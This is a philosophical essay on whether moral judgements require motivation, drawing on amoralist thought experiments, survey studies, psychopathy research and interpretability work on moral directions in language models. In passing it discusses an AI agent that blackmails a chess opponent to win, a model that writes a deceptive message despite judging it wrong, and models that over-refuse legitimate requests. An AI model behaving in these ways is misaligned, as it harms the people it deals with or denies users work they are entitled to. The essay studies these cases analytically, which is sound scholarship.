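Most internalists have therefore added a condition. Some, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, say that moral judgements motivate people whose minds are working normally. Others, including Smith and Christine Korsgaard, say moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational. Smith takes a moral judgement to be a belief about what one has reason to do, so someone who makes one without being motivated is irrational by her own standards. In both versions, the depressed woman can still judge that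 keeping the wallet is wrong, because she does not meet the condition.

The condition is hard to state without making the view empty. If "normal" means only "in a state where moral judgements motivate", the view is true by definition. If it means something more definite, such as having no mental disorder, externalists can describe a healthy, clear-headed cynic who knows what is right but does not care. The condition also weakens the argument from Hume, because a judgement that can occur without any motivation might be an ordinary belief.

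Other internalists, known as communal internalists, hold that a person can make moral judgements only if she belongs to a community where such judgements generally motivate people. Jon Tresan, who defends a view of this kind, compares moral judgements to planets. An object counts as a planet only if it orbits a star, but this is because of how we classify objects, not because the object's nature forces it to orbit. Similarly, a belief might count as a moral judgement only if beliefs like it tend to be accompanied by motivation in the believer's community, even if the belief itself motivates nobody.

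Neither the depressed woman nor the cynic is a problem for this view. James Dreier's version also counts a person's own past motivation. That would help if everyone in a town became depressed at once, since it would be odd to say that they had all stopped having moral opinions.

### A planet of amoralists

The communal version rules out a world where nobody has ever cared about morality. Lenman imagines a planet called Amorality, whose inhabitants are much better than we are at discovering moral facts. Their universities have morality departments, where moral scientists record which acts are right. People find the results interesting, as we might find pure mathematics interesting, but the results never change anyone's desires or conduct.

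Lenman thinks this story is preposterous, and that Hare's account explains why. People can use "good" to mean "what other people call good" only if some of those other people mean more by it. If everyone used it in this inverted-commas sense, it would mean what other people call what other people call good, and so on without end. An amoralist in an ordinary society can use the word this way because other people there mean more by it, but nobody on Amorality does.

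Lenman uses the story against externalism in general. An externalist might try to explain why a planet of amoralists is absurd by saying, for example, that human nature makes it impossible to be indifferent to human flourishing. Lenman replies that this would make a single amoralist just as absurd. But communal internalism fits the intuitions he describes, because it allows one amoralist and rules out a planet of them. The story therefore supports communal internalism better than it supports his own view that every moral judgement involves some desire.

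Lenman could still ask what an individual amoralist is thinking when she judges that an act is wrong, if she isn't just thinking that other people call it wrong. A communal internalist can answer, as Burge did about arthritis, that the amoralist has the same thought as her neighbours because she learned the word from them, takes part in their arguments and accepts correction.

Some externalists say they can easily imagine Amorality. Their opponents suspect them of tacitly assuming that someone cares about the moral scientists' findings. Here each side reports its own intuitions and explains away the other's.

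### Asking people who are not philosophers

Several researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking people with no theory to defend. Shaun Nichols gave 26 undergraduates a description of John, a psychopathic criminal who has hurt and killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John "really understands" that it is wrong, 85% of the students said yes.

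Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, tested the different versions of internalism on 176 people in Sweden, nearly all of them students. In their story, Anna watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. Asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give some, 76% of participants said yes. The figure was 79% when the story described her as mentally healthy or as deeply depressed, 60% when it described her as apathetic and 42% when it described her as a psychopath.

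Conditional internalists should expect more people to say yes about the depressed Anna than about the healthy one, but there was no difference. On their view, only depression would allow Anna to make the moral judgement without being motivated by it. The low figure for the psychopath came mainly from participants who had not studied philosophy. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that these participants thought a person without empathy could not make moral judgements.

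They also asked 101 students about a society whose citizens sort acts into right and wrong much as we do, but are never motivated to do what they classify as morally required. Eighty-two of the students said that the citizens could still think they were morally required to do those acts. This society is close to Lenman's planet, and most of the students did not find it preposterous.

Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated Nichols's study word for word with 93 people recruited online and reached a different conclusion. Only 48% said that John really understood. They also objected to Nichols's example because John might have some moral motivation that his greed outweighs, and because readers might credit a killer with understanding when they want to hold him responsible.

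In their main story, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classifies not choosing it as "morally wrong", but has not "even the slightest impulse or desire" to choose it. The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference and asked different people whether she understands, believes or herself thinks that it is wrong not to choose the left phone. In a comparison story, Anna prefers a black phone to the white one that benefits the children, struggles with the choice, buys the black one and later feels guilty. The table gives the percentage who said yes, with the number of people asked in brackets.

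| Anna's state of mind | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles, then feels guilty | 85% (33) | 80% (44) | Not asked |
| Listless after a personal crisis | 81% (43) | 70% (40) | Not asked |
| Psychopath | 76% (83) | 46% (79) | 49% (86) |
| Indifferent for no stated reason | 55% (42) | 36% (36) | Not asked |
| Only follows how others use "wrong" | 51% (77) | 45% (88) | 20% (75) |

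People were much more likely to say that the psychopath understands than that she believes. They also seemed more willing to attribute a moral belief to Anna when something familiar, such as listlessness, explained her indifference, as a conditional internalist would predict. But some of the groups were small, and not all of these differences were statistically significant.

The answers are hard to interpret, as the last row shows. Nearly half the participants said Anna believes it is wrong even when the story makes clear that she is using the word in inverted commas. Björnsson and colleagues conclude that the similar figure for the psychopath is poor evidence for externalism. They think most people probably have an internalist understanding of moral belief. An externalist can reply that participants who said no took Anna's indifference as a sign that she did not mean what she said, as we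 do with the friend who agrees about charity.

The two teams' results conflict most sharply when Anna has no excuse for her indifference. In Strandberg and Björklund's famine case, 79% allowed that a healthy Anna could think she ought to give. In the phone shop case, where Anna's indifference is unexplained, only 36% said that she believes she is acting wrongly. One possible reason is that people hear "could" as "for all we know". Another is that the first Anna is unmoved by one famine, while the second has never been influenced by anything she classifies as wrong. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered.

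*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues that the whole dispute rests on an ambiguity between thin and thick notions of belief. Roughly, a thin belief is taking something to be true, and a thick one also involves endorsing it or caring about it. The amoralist could then believe that an act is wrong in the thin sense but not the thick one. On the question of concept possession, this would favour the externalist, since even a thin belief that an act is wrong contains the concept of wrongness. A determined internalist would answer that the thin belief is only about what other people call wrong.

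Professional philosophers are divided too. In a survey of 102 metaethicists cited by Björnsson and colleagues, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 towards externalism. Such surveys cannot settle what a moral judgement is, but they make it hard to claim that internalism, or its denial, is obvious to anyone who understands the words.

### A model with correct verdicts and nothing else

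Suppose a language model always gives the correct verdict but is otherwise unaffected by it. It says that keeping the wallet is wrong, but when asked to help the finder, it writes the false message to the owner as readily as it would write a harmless one. The verdict doesn't affect its advice to other users either. A model would not fit this description if the verdict made it even slightly more likely to suggest returning the wallet.

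A simple internalist will say that this model makes no moral judgements and instead uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what people call wrong. The model's training makes this reading plausible. But an externalist can accept everything about the training and still hold that the model judges acts to be wrong without caring. As with the psychopath, the inverted-commas reading is a possible explanation of what the model says, but only someone who already accepts internalism has to adopt it.

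A conditional internalist must first decide what it means for a machine to be rational or to work normally. The depressed woman's judgement used to move her and would do so again if she recovered. A model could be in a similar position if its verdicts failed to affect its work only because it had been instructed to comply with every request. The imagined model's verdicts, by contrast, do not affect its work under any instructions. If it is rational and working normally, it is not making moral judgements. If it is neither rational nor irrational, like a thermostat, it does not meet the condition, and the rational version of conditional internalism gives no reason to say either that it makes moral judgements or that it does not.

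The communal version is the most favourable to the model because only it allows all the required motivation to be in other people. The model learned "wrong" from the writing of people who mostly cared about wrongdoing and used the word to apologise, accuse, and talk themselves and each other out of doing things. In posttraining, people also ranked and corrected its answers. If this training is enough to connect the model to their practice, its own indifference is no more an obstacle than the cynic's.

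A second model, trained only on the archives of Amorality's morality departments, might produce the same verdicts. A communal internalist would deny that this model made moral judgements, because nobody in the community it learned from had ever cared about the answers.

It is less clear that learning from a community's writing makes a system part of that community. Dreier's version, which requires only a connection to a practice where moral judgements often motivate, is easier for a model to satisfy than Tresan's, which refers to the believer's own community. But some connection is very easy to have. The machine with two trays took its labels from people who cared about wrongdoing, and it still had no thoughts about wrongness. Communal internalists state only a necessary condition, so a model that meets it must also have a state that functions as a belief, such as one that leads it from "keeping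 the wallet is wrong" to "the finder owes the owner the money".

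## What psychopaths can do with moral words

The philosophers' amoralist is imaginary, but psychiatrists and psychologists have studied psychopaths for decades. Some psychopaths seem to use "wrong" accurately without being moved by it. Experiments might show whether they understand the word as other people do.

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic description of psychopaths in *The Mask of Sanity*, first published in 1941. Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* quotes his account of an intelligent patient for whom goodness, evil, love and humour had no real meaning. The patient "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", but has no way of realising that he doesn't. Cleckley compared the condition to colour-blindness. He thought that psychopaths cannot understand moral values because they lack the emotions that would make those values real to them.

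In Michael Smith's example, the woman blind from birth has a machine that lets her name colours as accurately as anyone, so no test of colour naming would expose her. Cleckley's colour-blind man also passes for normal most of the time, but he makes mistakes when shown certain pairs of colours. If Cleckley's comparison is apt, a well-designed test should catch psychopaths making mistakes about right and wrong.

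The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who thinks that moral judgements depend on emotions, wrote in 2007 that psychopaths only seem to understand morality. He wrote that they "do not possess moral concepts", or at least that their concepts are fundamentally different from other people's. If the weaker claim is right, a psychopath who says "wrong" might be expressing a different concept, such as being against the rules.

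Researchers usually identify psychopaths with a checklist developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor scores a person on 20 traits, including superficial charm, impulsivity, habitual lying and lack of remorse. The maximum score is 40, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is 30. A lack of guilt and empathy raises the score, so people above the threshold tend to feel little of either because of how they were selected. The score does not measure whether they also misjudge what is wrong, and this is hard to study in people selected partly for lying.

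### The moral/conventional task

The best-known test of psychopaths' moral understanding comes from research on children. In the 1970s and 1980s, Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and other psychologists asked children about moral violations, such as hitting, which harm someone, and conventional violations, such as talking in class without raising a hand, which only break a rule. The table gives typical questions and answers.

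| Question | A pupil hits another pupil | A pupil talks without raising a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| How wrong is it? | Very | Slightly |
| Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it? | No | Yes |
| Would it be all right at a school with no rule against it? | No | Yes |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other pupil | It breaks the rule |

Children as young as three can distinguish moral from conventional violations. Both acts are judged wrong on the first question, so a test of whether children apply "wrong" correctly would miss the difference. The other questions test how judging an act wrong connects with seriousness, permission and reasons. Someone who used "wrong" to mean only "against the rules" should think that the teacher's permission makes hitting acceptable too.

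The moral/conventional task therefore tests part of the concept's role in reasoning as well as its application. It does not test motivation, because a child could give all the typical answers and still hit his sister.

### Blair's ten psychopaths

In 1995 the psychologist Robert Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths held in a secure psychiatric hospital. They tended to treat conventional violations like moral ones, saying that even trivial breaches would still be wrong with permission. Blair had expected them to treat moral violations like conventional ones and say, for example, that hitting would be all right if an authority allowed it. He concluded that psychopaths are much more likely than other people to fail to distinguish the two.

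Blair's explanation for the unexpected direction of the result was that the men wanted to be released, so they tried to seem reformed by insisting that every rule must be obeyed. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) points out that, on this interpretation, the men saw no more reason to avoid causing suffering than to avoid parking on a double yellow line, since both were simply against the rules. But Levy notes that other philosophers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same answers, that the men regarded all rules as moral.

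The reasons psychopaths give offer some support for Blair's interpretation. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, cites research by Blair and colleagues in which some psychopaths, asked why it is wrong to hit a child, replied that it was not socially acceptable. Nerantzi takes such research to show that psychopaths treat all violations as conventional. They may think that way, but the ten men in the 1995 study did not answer the questions about permission as if all violations were conventional.

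The study was also very small. Sackris points out that only six of the ten psychopaths failed to make the usual distinction, so an influential claim about psychopaths in general came from six men's answers. All ten were white and in the same kind of institution. Blair scored them from their files, leaving out four checklist items. Their average adjusted score was 31.6, so some may have been below the usual threshold of 30.

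### Taking away the reason to exaggerate

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), changed the task so that participants could not look good by condemning everything. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of violations, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to say which ones. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ and some of the groups of traits that make up the score did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

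Levy argues that the change also turned the task into one of predicting other people's judgments. Blair had asked the men what they themselves thought, whereas the new version in effect asked offenders which acts most people would think wrong regardless of the rules. An anthropologist can make that sort of prediction about a culture whose morality she rejects. Telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each category made the task easier still. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if offenders were working out how other people use moral words. Those who scored high on the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as lack of remorse, also did somewhat worse.

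Levy thinks psychopaths may know which acts people call morally wrong without believing that those acts are wrong. This resembles the inverted-commas account of the amoralist, but Levy does not infer a lack of belief from a lack of motivation. He predicts instead that psychopaths with no reason to impress anyone will deny, under the right questioning, that some moral demands bind them. An externalist could accept this reasoning, and an experiment could falsify the prediction.

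*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that tried to separate people's own views from their knowledge of other people's. The participants were American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits. Some said whether they personally found the act in each dilemma acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of society's standards, the traits should have had the same relationship with both sets of answers. The results suggested that people with more of these traits differ in both their own standards and their knowledge of society's. This partly fits Levy's view, but few of the workers are likely to have been psychopaths by Hare's criterion.

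Sackris overstates the case when he writes that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. Of the five studies he lists, one measured how men's skin responded to pictures, and another used moral dilemmas instead of the moral/conventional task. A third, by Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam, tested adolescent offenders and partly supported Blair. As Levy reports, the adolescents with more psychopathic traits could tell moral violations from conventional ones, but could not reliably use independence from authority to do so.

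### What larger reviews found

Researchers have also given psychopaths other moral tests, with mixed results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples totalling 4,376 participants. Some had answered dilemmas like the one about pushing a man off a bridge to save five people. Others had answered questionnaires based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. A typical question is whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. People score higher if they give more weight to universal principles than to self-interest.

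The correlation between psychopathic traits and unusual moral answers was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the questionnaires, though the questionnaire result was not statistically significant. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.41 to 0.67. The average was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

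These numbers make it unlikely that people with psychopathic traits generally have a severe deficit in the kinds of judgement tested. They are less informative about clinical psychopaths, because fewer than one in ten participants came from forensic or psychiatric settings. Most of the rest were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires about their own personalities. The analysis did not include the moral/conventional task.

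How the dilemmas were scored is another problem. Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice in psychopathy research and counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of a moral deficit. By this standard, a consequentialist philosopher who would make that sacrifice has a deficit too, though nobody would say that she lacks moral concepts.

A smaller analysis looked at which considerations people find morally relevant. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (correlation −0.26) and fairness (−0.17), but their concern for loyalty was close to normal. Marshall and colleagues do not treat these differences as deficits, because people without psychopathic traits also weigh such considerations differently from one another. Liberals, for instance, tend to care less about authority and purity than conservatives do.

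In 2020, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed 25 years of research on clinically diagnosed psychopaths. According to Sackris, they concluded that psychopaths appeared "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgements. Larsen has also cited the analysis by Marshall and colleagues as showing that researchers cannot rule out that psychopaths make moral judgements as well as anyone else. But the overall correlation in that analysis was small and statistically significant, so a slight difference fits the published data better than no difference.

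Standard tests may also miss the judgements psychopaths find hardest. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that most dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to anyone's distress. In the study, members of the public answered separate questions about frightening people and about physically harming them. Psychopathic traits affected judgements about causing fear but had little effect on judgements about physical harm.

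So far, psychopaths seem more like Smith's blind woman than Cleckley's colour-blind man. They answer most moral questions correctly, and the mistakes found in tests are fairly small. As with the blind woman, their accuracy doesn't settle whether they have the concept.

### Kumar's neutral standard

The philosopher Victor Kumar noticed that experiments on psychopaths seem to presuppose an answer to the dispute about motivational internalism. If a psychopath answers every question in the moral/conventional task in the usual way but does not care, an externalist will count his answers as moral judgements and an internalist will not, so the experiment cannot settle which of them is right.

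In 2016 Kumar proposed treating moral judgement as a natural kind, a category whose members share a cluster of features for some underlying reason. Chemists could study water before agreeing on a definition of it, by taking samples that were clearly water and finding out what they had in common. Psychologists can do the same with ordinary people's moral judgements and then see how closely psychopaths' judgements resemble them.

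Kumar used research with the moral/conventional task to identify the shared features. People who judge an act morally wrong tend to regard it as seriously wrong, objectively wrong, wrong in other places too, and wrong even if an authority permits it. This standard does not include motivation, so in principle both internalists and externalists could use it.

Kumar argued that, by this standard, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent, and he called their judgements "proto moral judgments". Psychopaths would then be poor counterexamples to internalism, since they would not clearly be making full moral judgements without being motivated. They would not show that internalism is true either, because a deficit in judgement might occur alongside a lack of motivation without explaining it.

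Kumar's standard allows for degrees, so it fits the idea that people can partly grasp a concept. But his conclusion about psychopaths drew on Blair's findings, which now look much weaker. If Aharoni and colleagues are right that psychopaths can draw the usual distinction, then by Kumar's standard their capacity seems largely intact. But if Levy is right that the offenders were only predicting other people's answers, the result shows little about their own judgements.

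An internalist can also ask why the list of features leaves out motivation, since it usually accompanies moral judgement. Researchers who included it would find psychopaths more impaired. The standard is neutral only if there is a good reason to leave motivation out other than that philosophers disagree about it.

### Is there a moral faculty to impair?

Sackris objects on more basic grounds to the idea that psychopaths have an impaired capacity for moral judgement. Researchers typically describe psychopaths as reasoning normally about most things but failing at moral judgement. He argues that this could happen only if some part of the brain, or some set of emotions, were devoted to moral judgement and could fail by itself. Since there is probably no such thing, he concludes that moral judgement cannot fail selectively.

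Research on the brain supports part of his argument. Different researchers have located the fault in the amygdala, the frontal lobe, the paralimbic system and the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two halves. Of two analyses that drew on 16 of the same publications, one found reduced activity in psychopaths' amygdalas and the other did not. More recently, *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence on another suspected region and found "predominantly null relationships".

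Sackris also cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings (fast intuitions) and a manual mode (slower, deliberate reasoning). On this view, people use both for moral and non-moral decisions, and no part of the mind is reserved for morality.

Sackris argues against the suggestion that psychopaths misjudge moral questions because all their emotions are weak. Weak emotions, he says, would disrupt far more than moral judgement. He cites a patient described by Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen who stopped speaking after a severe brain injury. After partly recovering, she explained that she had had "nothing to say" because nothing mattered to her. Psychopaths are often impulsive and promiscuous, which suggests that many things matter to them.

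But people can be bad at one kind of judgement without having damage to a faculty dedicated to it. Nobody has a part of the brain devoted to judging wine, yet someone with no sense of smell judges wine poorly because she lacks information she needs. Similarly, someone who responds weakly to other people's distress might judge most things normally and still be unreliable about cruelty.

A 1997 experiment by Blair and colleagues, which Sackris himself describes, suggests that psychopaths may have a problem of this sort. The researchers showed pictures to 18 imprisoned psychopaths and a comparison group while measuring their skin's electrical response. The psychopaths responded less to crying faces than the other men did, but equally to threatening pictures such as a snake or a shark's mouth. If the result is reliable, psychopaths can lack one emotional response without becoming indifferent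 to everything. Sackris also acknowledges a theory that psychopaths have trouble noticing information unrelated to what they are trying to do, and that theory does not require a moral faculty either.

Kumar's standard concerns how people think about moral violations, so he need not claim that moral judgement has its own place in the brain. It matters to his account whether the features he lists occur together, and Sackris cites studies suggesting that ordinary people do not consistently think about moral judgements in one way. Levy gives examples in which some features are present without the others. Pinching someone is wrong because it hurts, but it is less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers give each other permission to throw punches. People who think that God's commands determine what is right do not regard morality as independent of all authority.

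A few exceptions would not refute Kumar's proposal, just as dogs are a natural kind even though some have three legs. But if the features often occur separately in healthy adults, the task cannot show that a psychopath lacks a moral concept, because many people who have the concept would fail it too. A language model's failure would be equally hard to interpret.

### Psychopaths and AI agents

The convicted killer Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath, wrote in a book of letters from prison that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". The legal scholar Nerantzi quotes him at the start of her paper on the comparison between psychopaths and AI. A language model seems an even clearer example of knowing about guilt only through words.

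Nerantzi compares AI agents with subclinical psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but have enough self-control to lead fairly normal lives. She argues that both are "amoral calculators" that lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still work out how to achieve a goal. An AI agent told to win a chess game might blackmail its opponent if that were the best way to win.

Nerantzi also explains where the comparison fails. Psychopaths are conscious humans with an impaired capacity for certain emotions. She thinks current AI agents have no such emotions because they are not sentient, meaning they cannot feel pleasure or pain. These agents can choose how to pursue the goals people give them, but cannot choose or reconsider the goals themselves.

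She is mainly interested in legal responsibility, and uses the comparison to test whether people's views about it are consistent. Courts generally hold psychopaths criminally responsible. Anyone who agrees cannot exempt AI agents merely because they lack moral emotions, although there may be other reasons to exempt them, such as their inability to suffer. Anyone who thinks AI agents' lack of moral emotions excuses them has some reason to excuse psychopaths too.

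The comparison is less helpful for predicting how a model will behave. Nerantzi describes both psychopaths and AI agents as calculators of their own interest. But the psychopath on the train wants the cash, and he feels no guilt or sympathy that might stop him from keeping the wallet, even though he judges that to be wrong. A model has no obvious use for the cash, so if it has even a weak tendency to act on its moral judgement, that tendency might be enough to determine what it does.

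The psychopath might also give good advice about someone else's wallet, because he gains nothing if a stranger keeps it. Models usually have nothing to gain either when people ask them moral questions. A model's good advice is therefore poor evidence that it would act well when its own goals were at stake, as the chess agent's are when it can win only by blackmail. A model trained to please its users may also have a reason of sorts to write the finder's false message. In that case, some of what competes with its moral judgments would come from its training and instructions rather than from anything it wants for itself.

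Research on people also leaves open whether a system without emotions can be guided by its judgements. Nerantzi discusses Elliot, another of Damasio's patients, who lost much of his emotional life after a brain tumour and surgery. He could still reason, but he became helpless at simple decisions such as choosing a date for an appointment. Damasio thought that, without emotions, Elliot could not value one option over another. A scheduling program has no emotions, but it can choose a date because its designers gave it another way to rank the options. Training might likewise give a model a way to rank options by whether they are wrong.

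Sackris concludes that people who make other judgements normally can probably make moral ones too, because humans seem to use the same general abilities for both. This reasoning is not easy to apply to models either, because a model may have one skill without the other, as the weak link between moral reasoning and mathematics on MoReBench suggests.

### Giving the task to a language model

A model that used "wrong" to mean only "against the rules" should fail the moral/conventional task if it answered honestly and consistently. But the examples about hitting and talking in class have appeared in psychology textbooks for decades, so an examiner would need new cases. She might describe a chess club where members must wear grey socks and must not mock beginners, then ask whether it would still be wrong to wear other socks or to mock beginners after the chairman had lifted both rules.

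The psychopaths in Blair's hospital had a reason to sound more moral than they were, and posttraining may also make a model sound more moral than it is. If developers reward a model for caution, it might condemn the coloured socks along with the mockery, even if it could tell the difference. In Lazar's experiment with unjust and absurd rules, OpenAI's models were also indiscriminately cautious, though they refused requests rather than condemning acts.

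Aharoni and colleagues' solution, telling a model that exactly half of the cases are moral violations, would prevent it from getting a good score by condemning everything. But this would create another problem, because the model could pass by predicting how most people would sort the cases, and its training makes it especially likely to be good at such predictions. Levy's objection is therefore even more serious for models than for psychopaths.

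The examiner could improve the test by asking the model for its own view as well as society's, as researchers did with the online workers, although the model might produce both answers by predicting what people would say. The examiner could also check whether the model's answers affect how it responds to requests. After the chairman lifts both rules, one member might ask for help choosing red socks, and another might ask for a cruel joke about a beginner's first game. If the model answers that only the mockery is still wrong but helps equally readily with both requests, it has drawn the right distinction but doesn't use it when deciding whether to help.

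## What moral representations do inside a language model

Psychologists who test how well an offender understands "wrong" have to rely mostly on what he says. If a language model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes as it processes a story about someone keeping a lost wallet, change some of them, and see whether its verdict changes. They can then test whether the verdict depends on an internal representation of the act as wrong, and whether anything else the model does depends on that representation.

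### Reading, changing and splitting up a model's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. The list might have about 2,000 numbers in a small model and 4,000 in a larger one. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons process the result further. The model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state.

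Researchers use probing to find out what information these numbers carry. They run many sentences through a model, some about cruelty and some neutral, and record the hidden states. They then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it also succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states carry information about cruelty. The classifier usually takes a weighted sum of the numbers, and its weights define a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Hidden states for sentences about cruelty lie further along this direction than those for neutral sentences.

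In steering, researchers add such a pattern to the hidden state as the model runs and see whether the output changes. They can also remove the pattern, or copy part of the model's activity while processing one text into its processing of another.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a mixture of a few features, chosen from many thousands. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts in which it is most active, so the name they give it is a guess based on examples.

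Of these methods, only intervening on a model can show that a representation has a functional role. A hidden state might carry information about cruelty because the model has just read the word "mocking", but that information might have no effect on the model's verdict. A state's functional role includes what it would cause in other circumstances, and researchers create those circumstances by changing the state.

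Interventions need controls too. If an arbitrary pattern of the same size changed the answer just as much, we would learn little about cruelty from the effect. Researchers also see an intervention's effects only on the outputs they choose to measure.

### Directions for care, loyalty and authority

Many studies of this kind use Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for these five categories in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Seven of the models had only been pretrained, and the other seven were posttrained versions of the same models.

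The researchers began with short scenes written by psychologists. In one, a girl laughs at another pupil who has forgotten her lines in the school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more scenes in the same style, and experts checked them. The full set had about 200 scenes for each moral foundation and another 200 about breaches of social convention. To get a direction for care, for example, they subtracted the average hidden state for the convention scenes from the average for the care scenes.

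In all seven pretrained models, Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than material about social norms did. The gap between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so they overlapped a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen post about the foundation would outscore a randomly chosen comparison text 55 to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

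These models had not yet been posttrained, so they must have learned the distinctions by predicting text. Posttraining then changed the directions differently across models. It widened the gap for care by 0.35 standard deviations in one Llama model and narrowed all five gaps in one of the Qwen models.

In the steering experiment, the models rated items from a moral questionnaire while the researchers added or subtracted the direction for one moral foundation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the steering had not simply impaired them overall. The researchers chose the layer for each combination by looking for a strong, proportional response, so the result shows that most combinations have at least one such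 layer, but other layers may not respond this way.

The effects sometimes extended beyond that questionnaire. A direction running from authority towards care also shifted answers to a separate questionnaire about personal values, and the shifts matched psychologists' predictions in 76% of comparisons. But descriptions of the models' own political views shifted as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

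In four models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features. Steering with the ten features closest to a direction usually had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself. One of the features for care was active in descriptions of atrocities, which fits the concept, but others are harder to see as moral. The features assigned to authority included one for job titles containing the word "assistant", and one assigned to fairness was about the quality of scientific studies.

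Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined three pretrained OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The study used 240 sentence pairs, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty. In a 1-billion-parameter model, every probe reached perfect accuracy at some layer, though each test used only 16 sentences.

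The angles between the six directions are more informative. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.26, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The average would be close to 1 if the model merely detected moral subject matter, and close to 0 if it treated the foundations as unrelated topics. Reblitz-Richardson measured six non-moral distinctions, such as past versus present tense, in the same way, and their average was only 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common.

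Sentences about betrayal or cruelty are usually more upsetting than their neutral partners, so what they share may be emotion rather than morality. Reblitz-Richardson notes that emotional sentences with no moral content would help settle this, but did not test any.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. The direction for each kind of dilemma overlapped more with the directions for its own two foundations than with those for unrelated ones, and usually overlapped about equally with both. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". But the probes were trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they would not necessarily have detected a judgment even if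 the model had made one.

The interventions in this study are preliminary. In the largest model, removing a foundation's direction disrupted continuations about that foundation more than continuations about the others, and adding it had a larger effect at higher doses. Reblitz-Richardson did not compare these effects with those of a random direction, and the largest effects came from doses far outside the model's normal range of activity.

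In both studies, the directions indicate what a passage is about. The psychologists' scenes all describe something objectionable, so a direction for care indicates which kind of objection applies but gives little information about whether an act is objectionable at all. To find the part of a model that produces its verdict, researchers need to compare acceptable and unacceptable acts on the same topic.

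### One mechanism for cruelty and bad manners

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) made this comparison in 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Suppose a component affects whether a model continues "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The component might respond to moral content, to judgments of conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally". Researchers cannot tell which if they test only moral sentences.

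Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of short phrases, one better than the other. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), aesthetics (trimming or hacking a mansion's hedges) and evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it). The last group describes things, such as the harvest after good or bad weather. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs. The researchers kept 80 moral pairs, 107 about the other four standards and 40 about things.

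The models completed each phrase, with or without "morally" at the end. A phrase's score is the total probability the model gave to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones. The difference between a pair's two scores measures how strongly the model prefers the better version.

To find out what each attention head contributes, Liga and colleagues ran a model on the worse version but replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, repeating this for every head. If the model's approval of mocking the child rises when one head's output comes from the "comforting" version, that head helps to produce the verdict.

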